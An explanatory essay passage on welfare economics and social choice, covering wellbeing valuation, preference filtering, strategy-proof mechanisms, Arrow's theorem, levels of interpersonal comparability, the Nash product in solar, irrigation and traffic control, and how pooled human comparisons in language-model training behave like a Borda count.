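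British officials can convert the results into money. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* background paper recommended a central value of £13,000 for raising one person's satisfaction by one point for one year. If the barrier raised satisfaction by a tenth of a point for each of 200 residents, it would be worth £260,000 a year. The paper took the lower end of its range from the existing value of a year in good health, and the upper end from estimates of what people would pay for greater satisfaction. Willingness to pay therefore still affects the result, but a point is worth the same whether a rich or a poor person gains it. An MP asked about updating the 2021 guidance in June 2026, and Rachel Reeves, as Chancellor, announced no update (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*).

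When people rate their own well-being, one person's 6 may mean the same as another's 7. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers questions that should have had the same objective answer for everyone. The workers used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to demographic characteristics. People may also interpret the same well-being question differently. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2021), Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues observe that researchers make conflicting assumptions about which parts of life, what period and whose welfare respondents have in mind.

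The steps on the scale may also be unequal. Suppose the barrier would move ten people from 3 to 4, and a new park would move twelve people from 8 to 9. If all the steps are equal, the park is better, with a total gain of 12 points compared with 10 for the barrier. But if the step from 3 to 4 is one and a half times as large as the step from 8 to 9, the barrier is better, with a gain of 15 compared with 12.

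Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how much this matters. In their experiments, many people used the scale evenly or nearly evenly, and very uneven use was rare. They then reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. A plausible amount of unevenness could reverse the direction of about 25 per cent of the results, and this rose to about 60 per cent if the answers were treated as showing only the order of satisfaction levels. The effects of unemployment and income mostly kept their direction, but the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially. Life satisfaction surveys therefore seem a better guide to whether noise harms people than to how much money would offset the harm, which a council needs to know to compare the barrier with its cost.

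### Which preferences to count

Preferences, payments and satisfaction scores can all mislead when people have got used to something bad. Sen and Williams argue that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage or experience to desire freedom, even though freedom may be valuable to them. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

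A family that has lived beside the motorway for twenty years might offer only £5 for the barrier and rate their lives at 8 out of 10. The £5 may be about right if they no longer notice the noise and sleep well, but it is too low if they sleep badly and have given up hoping for anything better. Sleep records could help distinguish the two cases. But if the council uses those records to override the family's answer, it assumes that sleep is good for people whether or not they ask for it.

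Other preferences are well informed but hostile. Suppose the barrier is worth £40 to one resident, and a neighbour would pay £50 to stop it purely out of malice. If both sums count, the barrier is rejected. Harsanyi would leave out the £50, because he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social welfare function, even when they were among a person's true preferences.

He reasoned that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another. The neighbour remains a member of the moral community, so their own sleep would still count, but preferences that come from the hostile part of their personality would not.

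This is persuasive when the motive is clear, but the £50 is the same whatever the motive, and the neighbour can always give a different reason, such as that the barrier would block the evening sun. In the canal example, the farmers' dislike of being behind could be envy, which Harsanyi would exclude, or a belief in fair shares, which he might keep. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but concedes that Nelson gave no clear criterion for it, and leaves the problem for another occasion.

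Counting people's kindness towards others can also distort the total. Suppose two children lose the same amount of sleep, but one has four grandparents who would each pay £20 to help and the other has none. Counting the grandparents' wishes adds £80 to the measured value of helping the first child. Manski quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who explains that economists usually ignore such feelings so that the allocation of resources does not depend on who attracts affection or ill will. Manski also quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who think that economists committed to respecting people's preferences should not assume that everyone cares only about their own consumption.

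The council could ignore feelings about particular people but count views about how everyone should be treated. That would deal with the grandparents, but some general views are intrusive. Sen and Williams imagine a man who does not want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that a woman not read it. They deny that the second desire's greater strength makes it more important, since only the first concerns his own reading. In the same collection, the economist James Mirrlees suggests ignoring some effects of this kind where the man "could just decide not to be unhappy."

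Anyone who can decide which preferences count can control the outcome. For example, a council officer who may dismiss wishes as mistaken, adaptive or spiteful can reach almost any result and still present it as what residents want. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected to Harsanyi's exclusion of rash or overexcited decisions and called the resulting theory "internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty". The charge of inconsistency has some merit, because the theory infers utilities from people's choices and then replaces some of those choices with ones that nobody made.

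Harsanyi defends the filter on the grounds that it still relies on the person's own deeper preferences. This is convincing only if the person can confirm those preferences, and it does not cover spite, which he would exclude however deeply the person felt it. He also recognised that people value free choice in itself, which is a reason not to override them even when they choose badly.

However, a council that filters nothing lets the malicious neighbour stop the barrier. A reasonable compromise is to adopt a narrow filtering rule before seeing anyone's answers, and to publish the result with and without it.

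### When people gain by exaggerating

People may also answer dishonestly to change the result, as farmer D could by exaggerating a dislike of inequality. Suppose the thermostat uses the average of the temperatures that A and B report. A wants 19 degrees and B wants 23, so honest reports give 21. If B reports 27 instead, the average rises to 23. A can then report 11 to lower it to 19. They can continue until one of them reaches the thermostat's limit for reports.

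The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers every rule that uses people's rankings to pick one winner without chance, as long as at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, either one particular person always gets their favourite of the possible winners, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

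Suppose four residents vote for a noise barrier, three for a lower speed limit and two for a quieter road surface. The barrier wins. If the two who want the quieter surface prefer the speed limit to the barrier, they do better by pretending that the speed limit is their favourite, because it then wins by five votes to four.

The theorem does not apply when preferences are known to follow certain patterns. Suppose the cleaner, who wants 17 degrees, joins A and B, and each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. If the thermostat uses the middle report, it is set to 19. B could report 27 or the cleaner could report 10, but neither would gain by it, because 19 would still be the middle report. However, this rule ignores how strongly people feel.

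Payments can take into account how strongly people feel and still make honest reporting each person's best strategy. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the method between 1961 and 1973. Each person pays the amount by which their participation makes everyone else worse off, according to the others' reports. Suppose the council will build a barrier on only one side of the road, and three residents honestly report how much more their preferred side is worth to them.

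| Resident | Preferred side | Value | Payment | Gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | North | £60 | £50 | £10 |
| K | South | £40 | £0 | £0 |
| L | South | £10 | £0 | £0 |

The north side wins by £60 to £50. Without J, the south side would have won and the other two would have been £50 better off, so J pays £50. K and L pay nothing because the north side would win without either of them.

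If K claimed £55 instead of £40, the south side would win by £65 to £60. But K would pay £50, the difference between J's £60 and L's £10, for something worth only £40 to K. J cannot reduce J's bill by claiming less than £60, because the bill depends only on what K and L report. If J claimed less than £50, the south side would win and J would lose the £10 gain.

In general, each person pays

(the highest total value the others could get without this person) − (the total value the others get from the chosen outcome)

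A person's report cannot change the first term of the payment. After paying, they have their own value plus the others' total, minus that fixed term. They therefore want the controller to maximise the sum of their true value and the others' total, which it does if they report honestly.

Getting honest reports this way can be expensive for the residents. The council cannot give J's £50 to K and L, because they would then have a reason to inflate their reports and raise J's bill. If the money leaves the group, the three residents are £10 better off between them, whereas they would have been £50 better off if the council had built on the south side without asking anyone. The residents lose the £50, although the council can spend it on something else.

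Residents can also cheat together. If K and L each claim £100, the south side wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough. Even honest bids reflect income, so J may win only because J is rich. The council could give poorer people's bids more weight and adjust the payments to match, but it would need to know everyone's income.

### Using something measurable instead

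Many public systems rely on measurements instead of people's own reports. Hall and colleagues, who studied how to limit the output of household solar panels, use the term "proxy" for a measurement that stands in for people's true costs. They explain that people may want to keep these costs private, and that regulated infrastructure often has to use objective, transparent and verifiable criteria. A household that thinks its output was cut unfairly can check a meter reading, but not whether its neighbours were truthful about how much they would mind a cut.

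Hall and colleagues also point out that nobody can misreport a measured proxy, but people may still be able to influence it. A resident who wants the barrier could park a lorry next to the noise meter and leave the engine running.

Engineers sometimes count both a proxy and the thing it stands for. In *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*, Abbas and Cadenbach (2018) give the example of a business that cares about market share only because it affects profit. To find out whether a variable matters in itself, they suggest asking whether the decision-maker would accept lower profit for more of it. Similarly, if a resident would not give up any sleep or comfort for a lower decibel reading, the reading matters only as evidence about sleep and comfort. A formula that includes all three would count the same improvement more than once.

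Hall and colleagues consider a proxy good enough if it ranks outcomes in the same order as people's true costs would. This depends partly on how the controller combines the figures. Suppose the grid can accept 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from two households, P and Q. Each kWh is worth 10p to P and 15p to Q, but the operator can see only how many kWh each household exports.

| How the operator combines the gains | Best split between P and Q, using true values | Best split, using kWh |
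|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | 0 and 10 | All splits tie |
| Looks only at the smaller gain | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Multiplies them | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The proxy works if the operator multiplies the gains, because replacing kWh with pence makes every product 150 times as large and leaves their order unchanged. The proxy fails for the other two rules because a kWh is worth more to Q than to P. If a kWh were worth 12p to both, the proxy would work for all three rules.

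A household's first units of solar power replace expensive electricity from the grid, the next serve less important uses, and the household exports the rest. The operator does not know what those uses are worth. But Hall and colleagues show that it can still rank the options correctly from export readings alone if it measures each household's gain from the point where exports are zero and multiplies the gains together. This holds only while each household has power left to export. If the operator cuts output further, the loss depends on what the household would have used the power for, which the export meter does not measure.

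When a proxy fails the test, Hall and colleagues advise the designer to improve it, rely on weaker comparisons between people, or change the rule for combining costs. Improving the proxy may be impossible if the missing information is private. Changing the rule to fit what can be measured can change who gets the power. In the example, an operator who multiplies gains because kWh are easy to measure gives P half the capacity, while an operator who adds up true values gives P none.

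## Comparing one person's gains with another's

Even a grid operator that knew how each household ranked every plan would still have to decide when one household's gain justifies another's loss. Suppose households A and B could each supply 10 units of solar power on a bright afternoon, but the line they share cannot carry it all. B lives further along the line, so each of B's units uses twice as much of its capacity as one of A's. The operator can accept any amounts x_A and x_B, up to 10 each, as long as

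x_A + 2x_B ≤ 12

The three rules for limiting solar output that Hall and colleagues discuss each pick a different plan.

| Rule | A supplies | B supplies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut as little power as possible in total | 10 | 1 | **11** |
| Make the largest cut as small as possible | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Make the product of the two supplies as large as possible | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The first rule fills the line with A's power because each of A's units uses less capacity. The second cuts each household's power by 6 units. The third, called proportional fairness, results in each household using half of the line's capacity, which is 6 units for A and 3 for B.

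Moving from the third plan to the first gives A four more units and B two fewer. If a unit is worth the same to both households, this looks like an improvement. But if B is paying off a loan on the panels and a unit is worth three times as much to B as to A, then B's loss equals six of A's units and outweighs A's gain. Such a judgement is an interpersonal comparison, because it compares a change in one person's utility with a change in another's. In the mid-twentieth century many economists tried to do without these comparisons, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows how little they could achieve that way.

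### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied procedures that take each person's ranking of some options and produce one ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never runs in a circle.
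- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people.

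Majority voting on each pair of options meets the last three conditions but cannot meet both of the first two. Suppose three households vote on how to share 12 units.

| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Households B and C prefer plan 2 to plan 1, A and C prefer plan 3 to plan 2, and A and B prefer plan 1 to plan 3. Whichever plan they adopt, two of the three would vote to replace it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) observed that majority rule tends to be inconsistent in this way when people are dividing something up and each wants the largest share.

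Voting works better for the thermostat, where each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. With an odd number of voters and preferences of this kind, majority preferences never form a cycle. Giving up unrestricted domain is therefore a reasonable way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result when choosing a temperature, but not when sharing a scarce resource.

Relaxing the social ordering condition achieves less. If the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, some procedures meet the other conditions. But Allan Gibbard showed that all of them give a veto to every member of some fixed subgroup. If that subgroup is small, the procedure is undemocratic, and if it is large, the procedure rarely ranks one option above another.

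The most disputed condition is independence. The Borda count, a voting method, violates it. With four options, a voter's favourite gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options W, X, Y, Z and two voters rank them X, W, Y, Z. X beats W by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves X to the bottom, X drops to 9 points and W wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether W is better than X.

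The example supports independence because it shows how a voter could cheat, but the condition also excludes useful evidence. Gerry Mackie objected that in the American presidential election of 2000, it would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, though Nader was on the ballot. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls requiring independence of ethical judgements "an unfortunate idea". I think independence makes more sense for elections, where people have a reason to misreport their rankings, than for an analyst with honest information who wants to know how much each option matters to people.

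### What rankings leave out

Sen argued that Arrow had given his procedures too little information. Arrow excluded interpersonal comparisons because he shared a view that the economist Lionel Robbins had helped to spread in the 1930s. Robbins wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind" and concluded that such comparisons had no scientific basis.

In the solar example, A ranks the three plans (10, 1), (6, 3), (4, 4) from best to worst, and B ranks them in reverse. These rankings are the same whether a unit is worth the same to both, three times as much to B, or so much to B that losing it would mean losing the house. A procedure based only on rankings has to give the same answer in all three cases.

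The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example. Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and a reform would take a little money from Peter and give it to Paul. In a second case the reform is the same, but Peter is the poor one. In both cases Paul supports the reform and Peter opposes it, so anyone who judges only by their rankings must approve of it in both cases or in neither. As the Nobel Prize press release on Sen's work noted, ruling out comparisons "precluded saying anything worthwhile about inequality".

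Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels, for instance with gambles, does not remove the impossibility unless someone can compare the resulting cardinal utilities between people. Suppose there are only two plans, and B's utility is 1 for (10, 1) and 3 for (6, 3). The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so 0 and 1,000 would describe B just as well. The numbers therefore show only which plan B prefers.

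A third plan would let an analyst compare the size of one of B's gains with the size of another. But Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the independence condition forbids using the third plan to rank the first two.

Even crude comparisons between people are enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If the operator can tell which household is worse off under each plan, without knowing by how much, it can rank the plans by how well off the worst-off household is. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for utilities.

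Grades can work in a similar way. Suppose people grade each option excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group ranks the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method also meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that grades could be used. But the method relies on people meaning the same thing by each grade. If one person's "good" could be another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

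Robbins had a point, since nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. But Sen thought it easy to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost. He also cited the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that people could understand much about other minds without comparing them with their own.

Rough comparisons, like the one about Nero, are often enough to settle the choice. B's units use twice as much of the line as A's, so an operator who wants the largest total gain should take A's power first as long as a unit is worth less than twice as much to B as to A. An operator who knows only that a unit is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much to B as to A can safely choose (10, 1). If the range is 1 to 3 instead, the operator needs to know more.

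### Four levels of comparison

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of comparability, as do Hall and colleagues. At each level, certain changes to the numbers leave their meaning unchanged. If such a change alters a rule's ranking of the plans, the rule depends on something the numbers do not measure. Both papers use costs, but the table restates their results in terms of a person's utility, u.

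| Level | Changes that make no difference | What one may say | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level comparability | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | B is worse off than A | Maximin: maximise the lowest utility |
| Cardinal non-comparability | u becomes au + b, with a different a and b for each person | This change helps B twice as much as that one | Nash product: multiply gains over a benchmark |
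| Cardinal unit comparability | u becomes au + b, with the same a for everyone but different b | B loses more than A gains | Weighted sum |
| Cardinal full comparability | u becomes au + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Both B is worse off than A, and B loses more than A gains | Average plus an inequality term |

The multiplier a is always positive. All four results assume that the rule can handle any combination of utilities and respects the Pareto principle. Hall and colleagues also require continuity, which means roughly that tiny errors in the utilities cannot reverse a clear preference. All the results except the one for the Nash product also assume independence, which means that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two outcomes. Maximin needs two further conditions.

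To see why the first level rules out adding utilities, suppose each household's utility is the number of units it supplies. The plans (10, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4) have totals of 11, 9 and 8. Taking the square root of every utility preserves all the comparisons of who is worse off, but the totals become about 4.16, 4.18 and 4, so (6, 3) now has the highest total instead of (10, 1). The lowest utilities go from 1, 3 and 4 to 1, 1.73 and 2, so maximin still ranks (4, 4) first.

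However, comparing utility levels is not enough to single out maximin. A rule that must also treat people alike (anonymity) has to rank outcomes by the utility of whoever occupies some fixed position, which could be the best-off, the median or the worst-off. Maximin follows only if an equity condition is added. In Hall and colleagues' version, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes the outcome worse, provided it affects nobody else and leaves the order of the two unchanged. Shilov and colleagues mention the equity condition in a footnote as a "mild equity argument", but without it the rule could rank outcomes by the utility of the best-off alone.

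Someone must also decide what being worse off means, because the choice can change which household maximin helps. Suppose a unit is worth three times as much to B as to A. If the operator compares what the households lose through cuts, maximin gives (0, 6), which helps B because B loses more from each unit cut. If the operator compares what they earn from the power they supply, maximin gives (7.2, 2.4), which helps A because B earns more from each unit supplied.

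At the second level, each person's utilities have their own zero and unit, and the only rules that meet the basic conditions are dictatorships. Engineers sometimes try to avoid this by rescaling everyone's utility so that their worst feasible outcome scores 0 and their best 1, then adding the scores. Hall and colleagues point out that this violates independence, because changing an outcome that nobody will choose can change the scale.

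In the solar example, A can supply at most 10 units and the line limits B to 6, so each unit counts as 1/10 for A and 1/6 for B. One of B's units counts less than twice as much as one of A's, and the operator chooses (10, 1). If B's panels deteriorate and can supply only 4 units, each of B's units counts as 1/4, two and a half times as much as one of A's, and the operator chooses (4, 4). The deterioration raises B's exports from 1 unit to 4.

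The Nash product relaxes independence in a more controlled way. It allows the ranking of two outcomes to depend on one fixed benchmark as well, which must be worse for everyone than the outcomes under consideration. The rule is then to maximise

(A's gain over the benchmark)^(c_A) × (B's gain over the benchmark)^(c_B)

where c_A and c_B are exponents that say how much each person counts. Anonymity makes the exponents equal. If the benchmark is no exports at all, the plan (6, 3) has the largest product, 18. As with households P and Q in the earlier example, the value of a unit makes no difference, so (6, 3) still wins if a unit is worth three times as much to B. By contrast, the sum moves all the way from (10, 1) to (0, 6), since 6 × 3 = 18 beats 10 + 3 = 13.

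The Nash product depends on the benchmark instead. Suppose existing contracts allow A to export 4 units and B to export 1, and the operator measures gains from those levels. The best plan becomes (7, 2.5), which is better for A because A starts with more. Choosing between these benchmarks means deciding whether the plan should respect existing contracts. Shilov and colleagues note that no separate benchmark is needed if each person's scale already has a meaningful zero and only the units are unknown.

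At the third level, a unit of utility means the same for everyone, so the operator can add. Adding 5 to B's utility in every plan, perhaps because B has other income, doesn't affect which plan has the largest sum, though it would change which plan maximin selects. The basic conditions allow any weights that are not negative, as long as at least one is positive, and anonymity makes them equal. (Harsanyi reached a weighted sum by a different route, from assumptions about choice under risk.)

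With equal weights, B can export only 1 unit because of where B happens to live. Sen objected to a similar result in utilitarianism, which gives a smaller share of income to someone who gets less utility from it because of a disability. The four levels don't determine whether this is unfair to B or a sensible use of a crowded line, which is a question about values.

With full comparability, the operator can compare both levels and differences, and many more rules become available. They all consist of the average utility plus a term that depends on how far each person is from the average. If everyone's distance from the average doubles, this term must double too, and the overall score must rise whenever anyone's utility rises. One simple version is

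(1 − γ) × average utility + γ × lowest utility

where γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, says how much the worst-off person matters. For the solar owners, any γ below one third selects (10, 1) and any γ above it selects (4, 4). At exactly one third, both plans score 4, and so does (6, 3). No fact about electricity or the households' preferences tells the operator what γ should be.

Roberts shows that even full comparability restricts the rules considerably. Suppose the operator judges that utilities of 10 and 10 are as good as 8 and 14. It must also judge them as good as 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, because these pairs differ only by a change of scale. A rule that relies only on full comparability therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. It also cannot take account of whether everyone is poor or rich, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility makes no difference.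 To do that, the operator would need an independent standard, such as a level of utility below which a life counts as deprived.

Shilov and colleagues prove that the level also limits how engineers can report their results. With totals of 11 and 9, (10, 1) appears 22 per cent better than (6, 3), but adding 100 to B's utilities would reduce this to about 2 per cent. An engineer can say that the step from 9 to 11 is twice as large as the step from 8 to 9, because that remains true whatever constants are added. Percentages are meaningful for the Nash product, which is 12.5 per cent larger for (6, 3) than for (4, 4) whatever units the households use.

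### An equal outcome that is worse for everyone

An engineer who wants a fair result might instead minimise an index of inequality. The best known is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For two people, it is the gap between them divided by twice their total, so the plan (6, 3) has an index of 3/18, or one sixth. A plan in which each household supplies 2 units has an index of 0. Minimising the index therefore selects (2, 2) over (6, 3), even though A would lose four units and B one.

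Hall and colleagues show that the same problem arises with costs. Costs of 1 and 2 are better for both people than costs of 3 and 3, but the second pair scores better on the Gini index. They found the same defect in several other common measures of inequality, including the Jain index. All of these measures violate the Pareto principle when an engineer uses them as the objective.

Hardly anyone would say that (2, 2) is better overall, and neither household would choose it, though someone who values equality for its own sake could say it is better in one respect. The indices are still useful for describing how unequal a system is, and they can also form part of an objective. For example, multiplying the average supply by 1 minus the Gini index gives 3.75 for (6, 3) and 2 for (2, 2), so the operator no longer wastes power just to make the households equal. The plan (4, 4) scores 4, so this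 objective still ranks an equal plan above (6, 3) when the worse-off household benefits from it.

### Water rights and traffic

Shilov and colleagues apply the four levels to irrigation. A farmer's gain from water depends on the crop, the land, the season and the rain, and they conclude that a regulator cannot compare these gains between farmers. They therefore use the Nash product. Farmers usually own rights to different amounts of water, so Shilov and colleagues drop anonymity and use each farmer's rights as the exponent on that farmer's term in the product.

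Farmers C and D, from the earlier example, share 90 hours of canal water. If each farmer's gain is proportional to the water they receive, the regulator maximises

(q_C × x_C)^(c_C) × (q_D × x_D)^(c_D)

where q is what an hour is worth to a farmer, x is the number of hours they get and c is their water rights. The values q_C and q_D again make no difference to which division is best. Each farmer's share of the water equals their share of the rights. If C has twice as many rights as D, then C gets 60 hours and D gets 30, whether an hour is worth £4.90 or £2 to D.

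Many places already divide irrigation water in proportion to rights, and Shilov and colleagues offer their result as a new way to understand the practice. The result explains why a regulator who can't compare farmers' gains might divide water in proportion to some quantity, but not why that quantity should be existing rights. The regulator could instead use the number of people living on each farm, and the same mathematics would give a different division. The town and the fishery downstream would get no exponent if they have no rights.

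The benchmark for measuring gains is also a choice. Shilov and colleagues measure each farmer's gain relative to receiving no water and ignore what farmers spend before the season starts, partly because farmers may not disclose it. They consider this reasonable when only water rights should influence the division of water.

Their traffic example has 40 long-distance commuters, who drive to a junction, and 40 short-distance commuters, who start there. Everyone then takes either a fast or a slow road to the same destination. To see what the choice of level does, suppose the slow road always takes 20 minutes, and the fast road takes a quarter of a minute multiplied by the number of cars on it. The long-distance commuters have already driven for 15 minutes when they reach the junction.

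Without control, all 80 drivers use the fast road, which then also takes 20 minutes. The total delay is lowest when 40 drivers use each road, which cuts the time on the fast road to 10 minutes. The three levels that Shilov and colleagues consider lead to different answers about who should use the fast road.

| Level | Who uses the fast road | Long-distance journey | Short-distance journey |
|---|---|---|---|
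| Unit comparability, equal weights | Any 40 drivers | Depends on who is chosen | Depends on who is chosen |
| Full comparability, extra weight on the longest journey | Long-distance commuters | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Non-comparability, with uncontrolled traffic as the benchmark | Everyone, on half of the days | 30 minutes on average | 15 minutes on average |

The sum depends only on the total delay, so it doesn't matter which drivers use the fast road. The rule that gives extra weight to the longest journey compensates long-distance commuters for the delay they have already had. That delay is the same with and without control, so it doesn't affect the Nash product, which gives every driver an average saving of 5 minutes.

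Shilov and colleagues give a reason for each level of comparability. Tolls often treat time as money and ignore differences in income, which suits unit comparability. Everyone has 24 hours in a day, which supports full comparability. But long-distance commuters may have accepted a long drive in return for a bigger house, in which case their delays might not be comparable with other people's. Delays are equally easy to measure in all three cases, so better traffic data would not resolve the disagreement, which is about whether people who live far away should bear the consequences themselves.

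### Whether comparability settles the rule

Shilov and colleagues say that the degree of comparability, together with the chosen conditions, "determines" which rule a designer should use. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, that if certain comparisons are meaningless, then certain rules are arbitrary. This claim helps identify inconsistent designs. For example, an operator who adds up households' kilowatt-hours as if each one were worth the same to everybody is comparing the households' gains, even if the operator says that nobody can.

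But the designer still has to choose the level of comparability, so the value judgement has moved from the choice of rule to this choice. Shilov and colleagues accept that it can be "a deliberate decision guided by politics, social agreements, and public sentiment". They add that a designer can also reverse their procedure, starting with the desired rule and working out what comparisons it needs. Hall and colleagues describe the level of comparability as partly "a normative stance". Someone who wants to protect the worst-off can therefore decide to compare only utility levels, and someone who wants the largest total can compare only units of utility.

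This may still be an improvement, because many people would find it easier to discuss whether long-distance commuters deserve compensation than whether to multiply or add. But an engineer may present the level as a technical finding, and then nobody will discuss it.

An operator with more information also doesn't have to use all of it. The full-comparability rule becomes the sum when γ is 0 and maximin when γ is 1. Hall and colleagues suggest that adding may be plausible for identical rooftop systems with the same tariff, because a unit is then worth the same to every owner. But an operator who knows that much can probably also tell which owner is worse off, and so could use maximin too. In the solar example, knowing that a unit is worth the same to A and B doesn't settle the choice between (10, 1) and (4, 4).

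Roberts reports that only three approaches remain under full comparability if we add the condition that people whose utility is the same in two outcomes must not affect how those outcomes rank. The three are to look at total utility, the worst-off person or the best-off person. He does not claim that comparability alone can decide between them.

Another difficulty is that what an operator knows does not determine which rule it should use. Hall and colleagues recommend the Nash product when the value of a unit differs between households and the operator does not know by how much. But Roberts emphasises that a comparison can be unknown without being meaningless. Someone who wants the largest total gain but lacks the information can still rank the plans whose order is certain, or estimate the missing values.

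When the operator has to estimate how much a unit is worth to each person, the best plan can depend on whose units it uses, even if its beliefs stay the same. Suppose a unit is equally likely to be worth the same to B as to A, or four times as much to B. If the operator measures everything in A's units, a unit is worth 2.5 to B on average, and (0, 6) beats (10, 1) by 15 to 12.5. If it measures everything in B's units, a unit is worth 1 or 0.25 to A, which averages 0.625, and (10, 1) beats (0, 6) by 7.25 to 6. This is a good argument for the Nash product, which avoids the problem, though the operator still has to justify its benchmark.

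Sometimes the missing values are partly factual. A household's loan repayments, for example, are evidence about how much it would suffer from losing income. Where the comparison is a matter of opinion, Sen notes that opinions may differ, and combining them looks like another problem of social choice.

### Pooled comparisons in AI training

Sometimes a system uses a rule for combining preferences that nobody deliberately chose. To train a language model, developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a single set of scores to all the judgments, so that answers with higher scores are more likely to be preferred, and train the model to produce answers that score well. This treats the judgments as if they came from one person who sometimes makes mistakes, although many of the people may disagree with each other.

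In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data does not record what people disagree about, this standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer a brief answer to a medium one and a medium one to a long one. The other 45 prefer medium to long and long to brief. If people compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

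| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Medium | 45 | – | 100 | **145** |
| Long | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although most people prefer the brief one. If the developers had left out the long answer, the brief one would have won by 55 to 45. By choosing whether to show people an answer, the developers therefore affect how the others rank, as we would expect from the Borda count's failure of independence.

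The medium answer may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Roberts defends the Borda count as a reasonable guess for someone who wants to maximise total utility but has only rankings. Without other information, each step down a person's ranking is as likely to be large as any other. But the guess could be badly wrong if, for example, the 55 people have a disability that makes anything longer than a brief answer very hard to read.

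Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang examined how bad such mistakes can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). They defined distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could achieve to the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could have been up to twice as well off on average. They assumed that people choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger, and used β (beta) to measure how strongly choices respond to that difference.

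The distortion of the usual training methods grows at least roughly in proportion to β. When developers also keep the trained model close to the original, distortion can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare. Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion to about half of β whichever pairs people compare, and no method can guarantee much less. Its name refers to John Nash's concept of equilibrium, not to multiplying people's gains. These bounds describe worst cases, so a typical model may do much better. The definition of distortion also relies on comparing people's utilities, because it uses their average, which has no meaning unless a unit of utility counts the same for each person.

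## How much weight each person receives

An operator who decides that a unit of utility means the same for everyone can add utilities, but still has to decide how much weight each person's utility gets. Counting one person's utility three times satisfies the Pareto principle just as well as counting it once. Harsanyi tried to show both that society should add utilities and that everyone should have the same weight. The first claim follows from assumptions about risk, but the second needs a further argument, which is easier to dispute.

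### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi considered a society in which each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory. This means that it meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the person chooses as if maximising average utility. He assumed that society's own ranking of gambles obeys the theory too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities (apart from a constant):

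W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

These assumptions allow zero or negative weights. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) explains that the weights can all be positive if society also prefers any gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

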